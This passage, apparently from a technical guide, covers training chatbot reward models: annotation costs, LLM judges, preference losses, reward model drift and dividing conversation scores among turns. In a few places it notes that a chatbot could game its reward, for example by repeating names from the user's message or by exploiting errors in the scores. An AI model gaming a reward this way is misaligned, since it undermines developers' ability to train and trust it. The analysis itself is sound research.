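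With three such annotators, all three agree on 44 percent of pairs, and their shared choice matches the majority's 96 percent of the time, so the ceiling on a model's score is much higher for these pairs. But unanimous pairs are also likely to be easier, which would help explain why even the untrained pointwise model scored eight points higher on them. Meta's result gives little evidence about whether the models improved on pairs where people disagreed.

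Unanimous pairs also require many labels. In this example, annotators must supply about seven for every pair that the developers keep. Suppose the developers only want to know which of two models is better, and test both on the same pairs. With single labels, they need about four times as many pairs as with perfect labels, because the measured difference between the models is half as large. With unanimous pairs, they need about eight labels to match one perfect label. Collecting single labels on more pairs therefore takes fewer labels for this purpose, although the developers still need some repeated labels to estimate the ceiling.

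This calculation assumes that people agree equally often on every pair. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) ran simulations based on seven real datasets and allowed for responses varying more on some items than on others. It found that, for a fixed total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item could make a comparison more reproducible than collecting fewer on more items. The best number per item depends on the data and the measure, so developers should run a small pilot before they spend the whole budget.

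### Working out a budget

Finch and colleagues reported paying SurgeHQ's workers a target rate of 20 dollars an hour. The conversations in their study averaged 30 turns, about half of them by the chatbot.

| Task | Median time | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each whole conversation on eight scales | 2.8 minutes | $240 for 400 conversations |
| Compare two whole conversations on eight qualities | 4.4 minutes | $287 for 200 pairs |
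| Rate every reply on eight scales | 19.9 minutes | $2,240 for 400 conversations |
| Label every reply for sixteen behaviours | 25.6 minutes | $3,423 for 400 conversations |

Labelling every reply for behaviours cost about fourteen times as much as rating whole conversations. The researchers later recommended a smaller set of behaviours, which took 15 minutes per conversation to label.

Training needs far more labels. Yi and colleagues' dataset had about 160,000 turns. If a worker needs 20 seconds to answer all four questions about a turn, labeling every turn once takes about 890 hours, which costs about $17,800 at $20 an hour. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) reports a rate of $12 an hour for workers on the crowdwork site Prolific, which would lower the cost to about $10,700. Having three workers rate each turn would triple these costs.

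Twenty seconds is probably too low. Finch and colleagues' workers took about ten seconds to rate one reply on one scale and about six to label it for one behaviour. At those speeds, four questions would take 25 to 40 seconds, and one pass would take about 1,100 to 1,800 hours. Reading also takes time. For *F-Actor* (2026), twelve computer scientists rated generated dialogues for coherence and faithfulness to a given story. They took 56 minutes each, on average, to rate 60 dialogues, so getting three ratings for each of 240 dialogues took about 11 hours in total.

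A company that buys preference data from a specialist firm pays for more than wages. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Buyers can expect to discard much of the early data while they and the firm adjust the instructions. Preference data works best when the replies come from a recent version of the model being trained, so developers need new data as the chatbot changes.

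Testing has a separate budget, which depends on how small a difference the developers want to detect. Suppose they compare the average ratings of two chatbots on a five-point scale. They accept a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where none exists and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The number of rated conversations they need for each chatbot is

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

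Here σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the difference to be detected. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent chance. With the standard deviation of 1.4 in Liang and colleagues' data, detecting a difference of 0.1 points requires about 3,070 conversations per chatbot, detecting 0.2 requires about 770, and detecting 0.4 requires about 190.

A single round of training often changes ratings only slightly, so tests need to detect small differences. Fine-tuning alone raised the mean engagement rating of Yi and colleagues' chatbot by 0.07. Finch and colleagues calculate that, with 100 conversations per chatbot, they could detect a difference of about 0.4 points, assuming a standard deviation of 1. A test of that size would usually miss an improvement of 0.1.

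Detecting that 0.1-point difference takes about 6,140 conversations. Finch and colleagues gave students a $5 gift card for every six conversations they held and rated. At that rate, the test would cost about $5,100. A typical conversation took eight minutes, so paying $20 an hour would raise the cost to about $16,500. These figures assume that the ratings are independent. If the same people rate many conversations, their ratings reflect the same tastes, so the team needs more conversations.

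### Language models as raters

A language model can answer the same questions about the same conversations much faster than human raters can. Recent studies suggest that it can replace them for some questions, but is much less reliable at judging whether people enjoyed the conversation.

Language models' ratings match people's best for specific behaviours. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 and human assistants rated how much a chatbot flattered or agreed with its user. The model's ratings correlated with the humans' at least as well as the humans' did with one another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two language models judged whether emotional-support replies did things like soothe the user or reframe the problem. Their weighted kappas with the average of two experts ranged from 0.63 to 0.72.

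Language models have also matched people's labels for spoken conversations. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 agreed with the majority of five experts on 89 percent of 140 labels, while the experts agreed with one another on 77 to 88 percent. The model read text and the experts listened to audio, so they judged different content in a few cases.

Coherence seems harder to rate reliably than naturalness. For *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), people and a language model rated 360 conversations with coding assistants. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.70 for naturalness but 0.51 for coherence, which required following the logic of a whole conversation. The model still ranked the assistants correctly in 84 percent of the pairs that differed clearly in coherence. It was more useful for comparing systems than for labelling single conversations because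 averaging partly cancelled out its errors.

Results are weaker when models' scores are compared with the participants' own experience. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová et al., 2026) used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, who afterwards answered questions about how well the conversation had gone. The best model's scores correlated at only 0.32 with these answers. Models could usually tell a very successful conversation from a very unsuccessful one, but on ordinary pairs they chose the more successful conversation less than 70 percent of the time. Always choosing the longer transcript was right 61 percent of the time.

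Züfle and colleagues also tested the models on 200 calls about flights, in which people spoke to an AI system or a human agent. When comparing how well the agent did the task, human raters agreed with one another 84 percent of the time. The best model reached 65 percent, the same as a rule that chose the shorter call. The judges were open models with at most 30 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better. But in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 judged intention and style in 50 everyday dialogue samples, and its judgements had correlations of only about 0.35 with people's.

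Some studies report that a language model agrees with people more than they agree with one another. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* asked which of two conversations a user would find more satisfying. Kappa was 0.19 between human raters and averaged 0.34 between humans and language models. The models were not necessarily better judges than the people. If each person picks the majority's choice 75 percent of the time, two people agree on 62.5 percent of conversation pairs, but a model that always picks the majority's choice agrees with each person on 75 percent. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* is therefore mistaken to treat agreement among humans as the practical ceiling for an automated rater. In the satisfaction study, the models called a tie on 0.6 and 7.4 percent of conversation pairs, whereas people did so in 22 percent of their ratings.

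Pooling human labels can make a language model look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorted summaries of code and similar texts by how much human raters agreed, and found that pooled labels often made models appear to match or surpass humans when the humans disagreed. Developers should therefore report results separately for items people agree on and items they don't.

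Adding more language models as judges may not help much either, because their judgements are not necessarily independent. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studied advertisements in chatbot replies, found that a majority vote of eight language models did worse than one small model trained on human preferences.

A team could therefore have a language model answer the outside reader's questions about sense, relevance to the message and refusals in the form above, and pay people to answer the two about engagement. The team should first compare the model with human raters on its own conversations. *AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a statistical test for this that works even if each person labels only a few items. In simulations, models worse than the human annotators passed less than 5 percent of the time. The test requires more items for yes-or-no questions than for questions with several possible answers.

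Cost can still limit which model a team uses as a judge, because training requires so many judgements. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* found Claude Opus 4.5 too expensive for this and used a 3-billion-parameter model instead. *Echo-N1* (2025) found that leading language models were unreliable judges of how human and empathetic a chatbot's replies were, so it trained reward models specifically for those qualities.

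## Training a reward model on rated turns and compared responses

A reward model is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs a score instead of the next word. It can learn from human ratings of single replies or human choices between two replies. Each kind of label needs its own loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

### Learning from ratings and from choices

If raters answer yes or no, the model outputs a probability *p* that the answer is yes. The loss is −ln *p* when the rater said yes and −ln(1 − *p*) when the rater said no, so it is largest when the model is confident and wrong. For ratings from 1 to 5, the model can predict the rating itself, and the loss is the squared error. For example, predicting 3.4 for a reply rated 4 gives a loss of 0.36.

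A preference pair contains no number to predict, only the annotator's choice. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each reply a score *r* and assumes that the probability of choosing reply *a* over reply *b* depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}\qquad\qquad \text{loss}=-\ln P(\text{chosen}\succ\text{rejected})$$

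Suppose the reward model scores two replies to the rower with blisters, giving 1.2 to the question about joining a crew and 0.7 to "That sounds painful." The gap of 0.5 corresponds to a predicted 62 percent chance that an annotator prefers the question. If the annotator does prefer it, the loss is −ln 0.62, or 0.47, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator prefers "That sounds painful," the loss is 0.97, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient on the scores about 1.6 times as large.

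Over many annotators, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of people who choose the reply. If 75 percent choose the question, the gap that minimizes the loss is ln 3, or about 1.1. The gap therefore measures how consistently people prefer a reply, which can differ from how strongly they prefer it. A joke that 60 percent of people love and 40 percent hate gets a gap of 0.4, while a reply that 90 percent find slightly better gets 2.2.

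Annotators can also say how strongly they prefer a response, although Lambert notes that developers often reduce these answers to a simple choice before training. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) gave strong preferences more weight in the loss, which worked much better than the standard loss.

Because training on comparisons uses only the difference between two replies' scores, adding 10 to both changes nothing, and scores for replies to different messages need not be comparable. Nie and colleagues encountered this problem at Meta when they looked for conversations that their chatbot handled badly. Their reward model gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations, so selecting the conversations with the lowest average scores over-represented role-play and romantic chats fourfold. They instead selected conversations where the scores of several alternative replies varied most.

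Comparing replies to different messages might put the scores on a common scale. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), such comparisons produced better reward models than comparisons within one message, especially when the replies to each message were too alike. But another reward model supplied the labels in these experiments. People may find it harder to compare replies to different messages, such as a joke about rowing and a question about someone's divorce.

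Studies differ on whether ratings or choices train better reward models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used two datasets in which people had rated and compared the same responses. Across many base models, training on ratings worked much better than training on choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* found almost no difference on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, where the best model trained on ratings scored 93.0 and the best trained on choices scored 92.7. A model trained first on ratings and then on choices scored 93.7.

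Model size might explain the disagreement, since the earlier finding of similar performance came from models with about 70 billion parameters. These datasets also measure an assistant's helpfulness, so they may be a poor guide to engagement, but they give no reason to discard ratings. Developers can convert ratings into pairs by matching a highly rated reply with a lower-rated one, but they can't tell from a choice between two replies whether either was good.

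### Reading one reply or both

Bradley-Terry training uses pairs of replies, but the finished model is usually pointwise, meaning that it scores one reply at a time (*PaTaRM*, 2025). A pairwise model takes both replies as input. Meta built both kinds from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. For the pairwise model, Meta put the preferred reply first or second at random so that the model could not learn to favour a position.

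A pairwise model can represent cyclic preferences, which no set of scores can. Suppose a third of raters rank three replies in the order joke, question, sympathy. Another third rank them question, sympathy, joke, and the rest rank them sympathy, joke, question. Two thirds then prefer the joke to the question, two thirds the question to sympathy, and two thirds sympathy to the joke. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these choices would give all three replies the same score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the model assumes there are no such cycles and no differences between annotators, and that real preferences often violate these assumptions.

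The pairwise model is flexible but needs more computation. Ranking ten replies takes ten readings with a pointwise model but up to 45 comparisons with a pairwise one, according to *RewardAnything* (2025). The order of the replies can also change the pairwise model's result. *J1* (2025) trained language models to reason before judging answers, and its best pairwise judge was still inconsistent in up to 20 percent of cases when the order changed. A pointwise judge avoids this problem because it scores each answer separately, but it may give both the same score.

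Meta uses the pointwise model's scores to train its chatbot, then uses both the pointwise and pairwise models to compare versions of the chatbot. If the chatbot has learned to exploit an error in the pointwise scores, the pairwise model may not share that error. But the two models learned from the same kind of annotation and started from the same language model, so they probably share many errors.

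### Yi and colleagues' evaluators

Yi and colleagues' early attempt to predict coherence and engagement shows how weak a reward model can be even when its accuracy looks high. They trained their evaluators on crowdworkers' answers to the four yes-or-no questions about replies in more than 15,000 Alexa Prize conversations.

The evaluators did not read a conversation as a current language model would. One network turned each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a second condensed the last five turns on each side into a summary. The researchers then added features that they had designed by hand:

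- the topic, from 26 categories such as sports and films
- the kind of message, such as a question or a statement
- the names of people, places and other things that appeared in both the user's message and the reply
- how similar the two were in meaning, and how long each was
- how topics and kinds of message changed over the conversation

A small network took all of this as input and made four yes-or-no predictions. Training the four classifiers jointly worked better than training them separately, probably because the labels for one question carry information about the others. For example, a reply that makes no sense is seldom interesting.

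The table compares each classifier's accuracy with that of always giving the more common answer.

| Question | Replies labelled yes | Accuracy of always giving the common answer | Classifier's accuracy | Matthews correlation | Correlation with 1-to-5 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | 80% | 80% | 84% | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| On topic | 45% | 55% | 64% | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Interesting | 16% | 84% | 83% | 0.12 | 0.25 |
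| Want to continue | 71% | 71% | 75% | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The interest classifier was right 83 percent of the time, but a program that always answered "no" would have been right 84 percent of the time. Such a program would be useless as a reward because it would give every reply the same score.

The Matthews correlation coefficient reveals the problem. It measures the correlation between the predicted and actual answers:

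$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

*TP* and *TN* are the numbers of correct yeses and noes, and *FP* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong ones. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. A classifier that always answers "no" gives zero divided by zero, which researchers count as 0.

For 1,000 replies, of which 160 are interesting, the reported accuracy of 83 percent and coefficient of 0.12 imply that the classifier labelled about 40 replies interesting and was right about 15 of them. It missed about 145 of the 160 interesting replies.

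Yi and colleagues also report a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.80 for this classifier. Precision is normally the share of predicted yeses that are correct, and recall is the share of actual yeses that the classifier finds. Under these definitions, the reported values would give an accuracy of about 93 percent and a Matthews correlation of about 0.74. The reported figures are therefore probably averages over both yes and no answers, dominated by the many easy noes.

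The hand-designed features helped, since the Matthews correlation for interest was 0 with sentence representations alone. But some of them would be risky to use as rewards. If replies that share a name with the user's message tend to score higher, a chatbot could raise its score by repeating "Harry Potter" without saying anything about him.

For training a chatbot, the predicted probability matters more than the yes-or-no label. A classifier that gives dull replies a 5 percent chance of being interesting and good ones 30 percent would label them all uninteresting but still rank them correctly. The researchers' second test comes closer to measuring this ranking. It compared the predictions for 2,000 replies with annotators' overall ratings from 1 to 5, and the last column of the table shows the correlations.

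The correlations of 0.25 for interest and 0.4 for topic mean that the predictions account for about 6 percent and 16 percent of the variation in those ratings. Random error in the ratings lowers these correlations, so the evaluators may have predicted people's underlying opinions somewhat better. Even so, the correlations are too low to justify the abstract's description of the scores as "highly correlated with human evaluation."

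The two tests also rank the classifiers differently. Comprehensibility was the most predictable question, with the highest Matthews correlation, but it had the weakest link to the overall ratings.

### Later reward models for conversation

Google trained its chatbot LaMDA to score its own replies, which removed the need for hand-designed features. Thoppilan and colleagues collected 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, containing 121,000 turns, and had crowdworkers label the replies. They then trained LaMDA to take a conversation and a reply to it, and add the name of a quality, such as "interesting", and a rating of 0 or 1. The score is the probability it gives to 1. LaMDA has already processed the conversation to write the reply, so each score takes only a few extra steps.

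A capable language model still needs suitable labels. In *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on pairs of replies from chatbots that play a character. General-purpose reward models averaged between 47 and 71 percent accuracy and GPT-5 averaged 68 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

The researchers trained their own model, RoleRM, from an 8-billion-parameter language model. Trained annotators ranked five candidate replies at a time for qualities such as vividness, coherence and fidelity to the character. Each ranking gives four pairs if the researchers pair only neighbouring replies, or ten if they use every combination. Pairs of neighbours help the model learn finer distinctions, while pairing the best reply with the worst gives the clearest label. RoleRM averaged 88 percent, scoring 83 percent for coherence over several turns and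 88 percent for "attractiveness", meaning expressive language that engages the user.

RoleRM was trained and tested on separate data, but both sets drew on the same collections of dialogues and used similar annotation rules, so part of its lead may reflect familiarity with this kind of test. The researchers also kept a test pair only if the chosen reply was better in at least one respect and worse in none, which excludes difficult choices between a sensible reply and a more exciting one. The results are good evidence that general reward models judge character chat poorly, but weaker evidence that a model can reach 88 percent accuracy on ordinary conversations.

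### How preference models age

Nie and colleagues trained four pointwise reward models between September and December 2024, adding each new batch of labels to the earlier ones. The table shows each model's accuracy on the newest batch in its training data and on the next, unseen batch. Static labels come from stored conversations and live ones from annotators' own chats.

| Newest training batch | Static, newest batch | Static, following batch | Live, newest batch | Live, following batch |
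|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| 18 October | 72.1% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| 18 November | 72.5% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | – | 66.9% | – |

Across all later batches, accuracy was roughly 55 to 62 percent on static labels and 50 to 55 percent on live ones, where the models did little better than chance. After retraining, accuracy on the December batch rose to 74 percent for static labels and 67 percent for live ones.

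The retrained model did as well on the December batch as earlier models had done on theirs, so the December pairs were not inherently harder to predict. Harder pairs had been a possible reason for the low scores because *Llama 2* (2023) reports that reward models are less accurate when two replies are similar in quality, which could happen more often as a chatbot improves.

The chatbot's replies had probably changed. Each new version has its own tendencies, and a reward model trained on old replies has not learned which of the new tendencies people like. Batches may also differ in their annotators, characters or subjects. Nie and colleagues did not test a model on an older batch left out of its training data, so their results cannot separate the effect of time from ordinary differences between batches.

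The September model had lost most of its advantage by the next static batch. It scored 57 percent on that batch, then 56 and 58 percent on the following two, with 25 to 41 days between batches. A team that relabels once a quarter could therefore spend most of the quarter training with a reward model that barely predicts people's choices.

A team should collect new labels when the chatbot changes rather than on a fixed schedule. Before each round of training, it could have people compare about 400 pairs of replies from the current version and check the reward model against their judgements. That sample gives the model's accuracy to within about five percentage points, enough to detect a fall from 72 percent to 57. If accuracy has fallen that far, the team should collect a full batch of labels and retrain the reward model before optimising the chatbot further.

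The old labels are still worth keeping in this case. The December model scored 74 percent on September's static pairs, slightly better than the September model. Nie and colleagues credit their largely unchanged annotation guidelines, which kept old and new labels from contradicting each other. Old labels can mislead if people's tastes change, and *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to reduce each label's weight exponentially as it ages.

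Pairwise models may lose accuracy more slowly as the chatbot changes. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a model that takes both replies as input should depend less on which chatbot wrote its training data. This is theoretical, and Meta's results can't test it because they cover only pointwise models.

### Combining coherence and engagement

A team with separate scores for coherence and engagement still needs a rule for choosing between replies. *Echo-N1* argues that a single number is a poor summary of what people want from a companion, and instead uses a reward model that reasons in words. But reinforcement learning still needs a final number, so the reward model must still weigh coherence against engagement.

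A weighted sum lets a high score on one quality offset a low score on another. Yi and colleagues added their four predicted probabilities with equal weights. A threshold rejects any reply that scores below a minimum on one quality, regardless of its other scores. Thoppilan and colleagues used both rules in LaMDA. They discarded replies whose predicted safety was too low and ranked the others by a weighted sum of the probabilities of being sensible, specific and interesting, with a weight of three on sensible and one on each of the others.

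The choice of rule can change which reply wins. Here are three replies to the rower, with invented scores.

| Reply | Coherence | Engagement | Equal weights | Coherence weighted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds painful. I hope it gets better." | 0.95 | 0.15 | 1.10 | **3.00** |
| "An octopus has three hearts, and one of them stops when it swims!" | 0.35 | **0.90** | **1.25** | 1.95 |
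| "Blisters are a rower's badge of honour! Which lake are you on?" | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 2.60 |

Weighting coherence and engagement equally gives the octopus reply the highest score. If coherence counts three times as much as engagement, the stock phrase scores highest instead. Choosing the most engaging reply among those with a coherence of at least 0.6 yields the question about the lake, which is slightly presumptuous because the user never mentioned a lake.

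The threshold works well here only because 0.6 is a sensible minimum. At 0.75, only the stock phrase would pass. A threshold also gives no credit for coherence above the minimum, so a chatbot trained on it could drift towards replies that barely pass.

Weighted sums also cause problems when the scores use different scales. If engagement comes from a Bradley-Terry model and ranges from −4 to 4, while coherence is a probability between 0 and 1, engagement will determine almost every choice. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes converting each Bradley-Terry score into the probability of beating a reference reply, then adding the logarithms of these probabilities. This is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a very low score on one quality is hard to offset with a high score on another. If the scores in the table were such probabilities,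 the products would be 0.14 for the stock phrase, 0.32 for the octopus and 0.35 for the lake, so the lake would win without any threshold.

A fixed threshold works only if a given score indicates the same quality in every conversation. Nie and colleagues generated several replies to each message and kept the best one as training data only if its reward exceeded a fixed minimum. Because their preference model gave lower scores in longer conversations, this minimum would tend to exclude good replies from long chats. A yes-or-no classifier is a safer basis for a threshold, provided its scores match how often raters say yes, so that about 60 percent of the replies it scores at 0.6 make sense to them. A team could therefore filter replies for coherence with a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels, then rank the remaining replies for engagement with a model trained on preference pairs.

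## Dividing one conversation score among its turns

Many users, like those in the Alexa Prize, give only one score, at the end of the conversation. Training still needs a reward for each reply, so developers have to work out how much each reply contributed to the final score. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the credit assignment problem. One approach is return decomposition, which divides the score into a reward for each turn. (The return is the total reward for an episode, here the whole conversation.)

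### Many divisions fit the same score

Suppose a chatbot gives five replies to the rower with blisters, who then rates the conversation 4 out of 5. Here are three ways to divide that score among the replies.

| Turn | Chatbot's reply | Division A | Division B | Division C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Hello! How has your week been?" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | "That sounds painful. I hope it gets better." | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
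| 3 | "New rowers often grip the oar too hard. Are you in a crew?" | 0.8 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | "An octopus has three hearts!" | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 5 | "Good luck on Saturday. Tape your fingers before you go out." | 0.8 | 0 | 1.5 |
| | Total | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three divisions fit the rating equally well, because each adds up to 4. Division C looks the most sensible, though, since it rewards the useful advice and penalises the remark about octopuses.

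Ratings of other conversations can help. If similar conversations without the octopus remark average 4.5, the remark probably lowered the score by half a point. But if the chatbot opens every conversation with a greeting and ends every one with a goodbye, more ratings cannot show how to split credit between the two, because moving credit from one to the other leaves every total unchanged. Replies also rarely recur word for word, so the reward model has to learn which ones are alike. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, call the problem "ill-posed" because there are far fewer scores than steps.

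Return decomposition also assumes that the score is a sum of per-step rewards. This assumption fits the distance a robot runs, one of Ren and colleagues' examples, better than it fits a rating out of 5. A five-reply conversation and a ten-reply conversation can both deserve a 4, but the average reply in the longer one then receives half as much credit.

### Equal credit, changes in prediction and least squares

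Researchers developed the main methods for games and simulated robots, where a program may also learn its score only at the end.

The simplest method gives every step equal credit. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, call their version Iterative Relative Credit Refinement (IRCR). It rescales the final scores to a range of 0 to 1 and gives each step the whole rescaled score. If ratings run from 1 to 5, a 4 becomes 0.75, so all five replies to the rower get 0.75. When the same step occurs in several episodes, IRCR averages its rewards. If the octopus remark also appeared in a conversation rated 2, which becomes 0.25, its reward would fall to 0.5.

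All differences between turns come from this averaging. Averaging works well in a small maze, where a program visits the same square many times. In conversation, the same reply almost never follows the same history twice, so a neural network has to do the averaging by giving similar rewards to similar replies.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) instead trains a network to predict the final score at every step, then credits each step with the change from the previous prediction. The rower's conversation might look like this, with invented predictions.

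| Turn | Predicted final score after the reply | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Greeting | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2. Sympathy | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| 3. Advice and question | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| 4. Octopus | 3.2 | −0.5 |
| 5. Good luck | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Correction at the end | | 0.2 |

The greeting's 3.0 is roughly what an average conversation would score, so it does not mean the greeting was good. The credits for the five replies add up to the last prediction, 3.8, and RUDDER adds the missing 0.2 at the end.

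Errors in the predictions become errors in the credit. If the network lowers its prediction after turn 4 only because it has seen few conversations about octopuses, the chatbot is wrongly penalised. Arjona-Medina and colleagues use a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier steps, partly because its errors at neighbouring steps tend to be similar and so cancel out when one prediction is subtracted from the next.

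They also prove that a division that preserves every episode's total leaves the best policy unchanged, so a poor division only slows learning. But this guarantee applies to a policy that maximises the total over the whole episode. The dialogue studies described below trained their chatbots on the reward for one reply at a time, so a wrong division could teach a chatbot the wrong behaviour.

The third method, least-squares return decomposition, trains a reward model to give each reply a number such that the numbers add up to the user's score. Its loss is the squared error of the total:

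$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D}\left[\left(R(\tau)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right)^2\right]$$

Here τ is a conversation from the collection *D*, *R*(τ) is its score and *T* is its number of replies. The reward model, with parameters θ, gives a reward *r* to each reply *a*ₜ based on the reply and the conversation before it, *s*ₜ.

Suppose the model currently gives the five replies rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4. These add up to 3.5, which is 0.5 below the conversation's score of 4, so the squared error is 0.25. The loss pushes all five rewards up equally, including the one for the octopus remark. The model can learn to reward replies differently only by fitting many conversations at once.

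Computing every reward in a long conversation takes a lot of computation. Ren and colleagues' randomised return decomposition (RRD) picks *K* replies at random and multiplies the sum of their rewards by *T*/*K* to estimate the conversation's total reward. If *K* is 2, picking turns 2 and 3 gives an estimate of 2.5 × (0.6 + 1.2), or 4.5, while picking turns 4 and 5 gives 2. The squared error averages 1.15 over all ten pairs.

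Of that 1.15, 0.25 is the original error and the other 0.90 arises because the five rewards are uneven. Random sampling therefore adds a penalty for uneven rewards. The penalty is zero when *K* equals *T* and grows as *K* shrinks, until at *K* = 1 RRD reduces to a form of equal credit.

In most of Ren and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, RRD did better with the penalty than without it. The penalty favours the most even division that fits the scores. For the rower's conversation alone, that is 0.8 for every reply. This lets RRD choose among divisions, but its preference for even rewards is built into the method and isn't based on anything users said.

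### GELI: adding facial expressions

Lee, Park and colleagues applied these methods to dialogue in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024), later published as *Global Reward to Local Rewards*. They used CANDOR, a set of 1,656 video conversations between people, averaging 31 minutes each. After each conversation, the participants rated how positive or negative they had felt during it.

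The researchers trained reward models on 500 of these conversations, each with a single score for about 60 turns. The conversations also included few failures, since 77 percent scored 70 or higher out of 100 and only 2 percent scored below 50.

Their method, GELI, combines this "global explicit" score with a "local implicit" hint from the listener's face. A classifier labels the listener's expression after each turn, and the hint is 1 if the listener looks happy and 0 otherwise. The reward model reads only text, but its loss has two parts:

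$$L=\lambda L_{\text{score}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{face}}$$

The first part is the RRD loss, and the second is the squared difference between each turn's reward and its facial hint. The number λ sets the balance between them.

The hint is weak. When people judged from the text alone whether a turn would make the listener feel positive, their judgements averaged only 0.087 higher for turns that had received a happy expression.

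On 50 test conversations, RRD's totals had a mean squared error of 172, compared with 245 for always guessing the average score, or a typical error of about 13 points instead of 16. RUDDER (286) and IRCR (394) did worse than guessing the average, though the comparison is unfair to IRCR, which is not designed to make the rewards add up to the conversation's score. RRD with facial hints scored 177, about the same as RRD alone.

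Lee and colleagues then used the reward models to train Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Crowdworkers read part of a conversation and six possible next replies, including the one the person had given. For each question, they could select as many replies as they liked. The table shows how often they selected each source.

| Source of the reply | Would talk to it again | Interesting | Makes the user feel positive | Specific | Sensible |
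|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real person | 17% | 17% | 16% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 2 before this training | 28% | 24% | 27% | 77% | 80% |
| Trained on RRD alone | 11% | 18% | 16% | 69% | 69% |
| Trained on facial hints alone | 26% | 19% | 25% | 68% | 90% |
| Trained on both (GELI) | 42% | 38% | 44% | 80% | 81% |

Dividing the score with RRD alone made the chatbot worse on every question. A likely reason is that the rewards were nearly the same for every turn, which RRD's penalty encourages, so they gave the chatbot little guidance about which replies to prefer. Their variance was 0.023, against 0.078 after the researchers added facial hints. If the training code rescaled the rewards, as the paper's settings suggest, it would have magnified these small differences, including accidental ones. RRD alone fitted the conversation scores slightly better than GELI did, so a good fit to those scores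 is weak evidence that the division is useful.

The gain from 28 to 42 percent is unlikely to come only from the choice of conversations, since each source had 300 judgements. But Lee and colleagues trained each version once, which weakens the evidence because another training run might have produced a different gap. The results also varied widely across three sets of 100 conversation excerpts, with standard deviations of 7 points for talking again and 12 for positive feelings. On SODA, a collection of dialogues written by a language model, GELI raised the share who would talk to the chatbot again only from 66 to 70 percent, while RRD alone lowered it to 30.

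The low scores for real people are another reason to doubt what the crowdworkers were measuring. In the paper's example, the human reply begins "Uh huh. Yeah. Uh huh. Yeah.", which is normal in speech but looks poor next to a fluent written paragraph. Most participants had enjoyed these conversations, yet the crowdworkers would talk to the person again in only 17 percent of cases. Their judgements may therefore reflect a preference for polished, warm writing. They were also judging single replies from outside the conversation, so the results do not show that people would enjoy a whole conversation with the trained chatbot.

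### A language model divides the score

Facial hints require video and a hand-written rule for turning expressions into rewards. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) replaces the rule with o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The method, LLM-GELI, gives o3-mini the whole transcript and the final score, with instructions to find the turns that mattered and give each a positive, negative or zero value, so that the values add up to the score. A smaller reward model learns to predict these values from the text and is then used to train Llama 2.

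In the text-only version, o3-mini receives only the transcript and the score. In the multimodal version, it also receives descriptions of the listener's behaviour, including pitch, loudness, gaze, nods, smiles and facial expressions.

As before, crowdworkers said which chatbots they would talk to again, but this time they chose among more replies, so the percentages are not comparable with those above. The table includes ESConv, a collection of emotional support conversations between people.

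| Training of Llama 2 | CANDOR | SODA | ESConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 16% | 5% | 17% |
| RRD alone | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| Original GELI | 23% | 6% | 31% |
| LLM-GELI, text only | 20% | 4% | 31% |
| LLM-GELI, multimodal | 21% | 6% | 40% |

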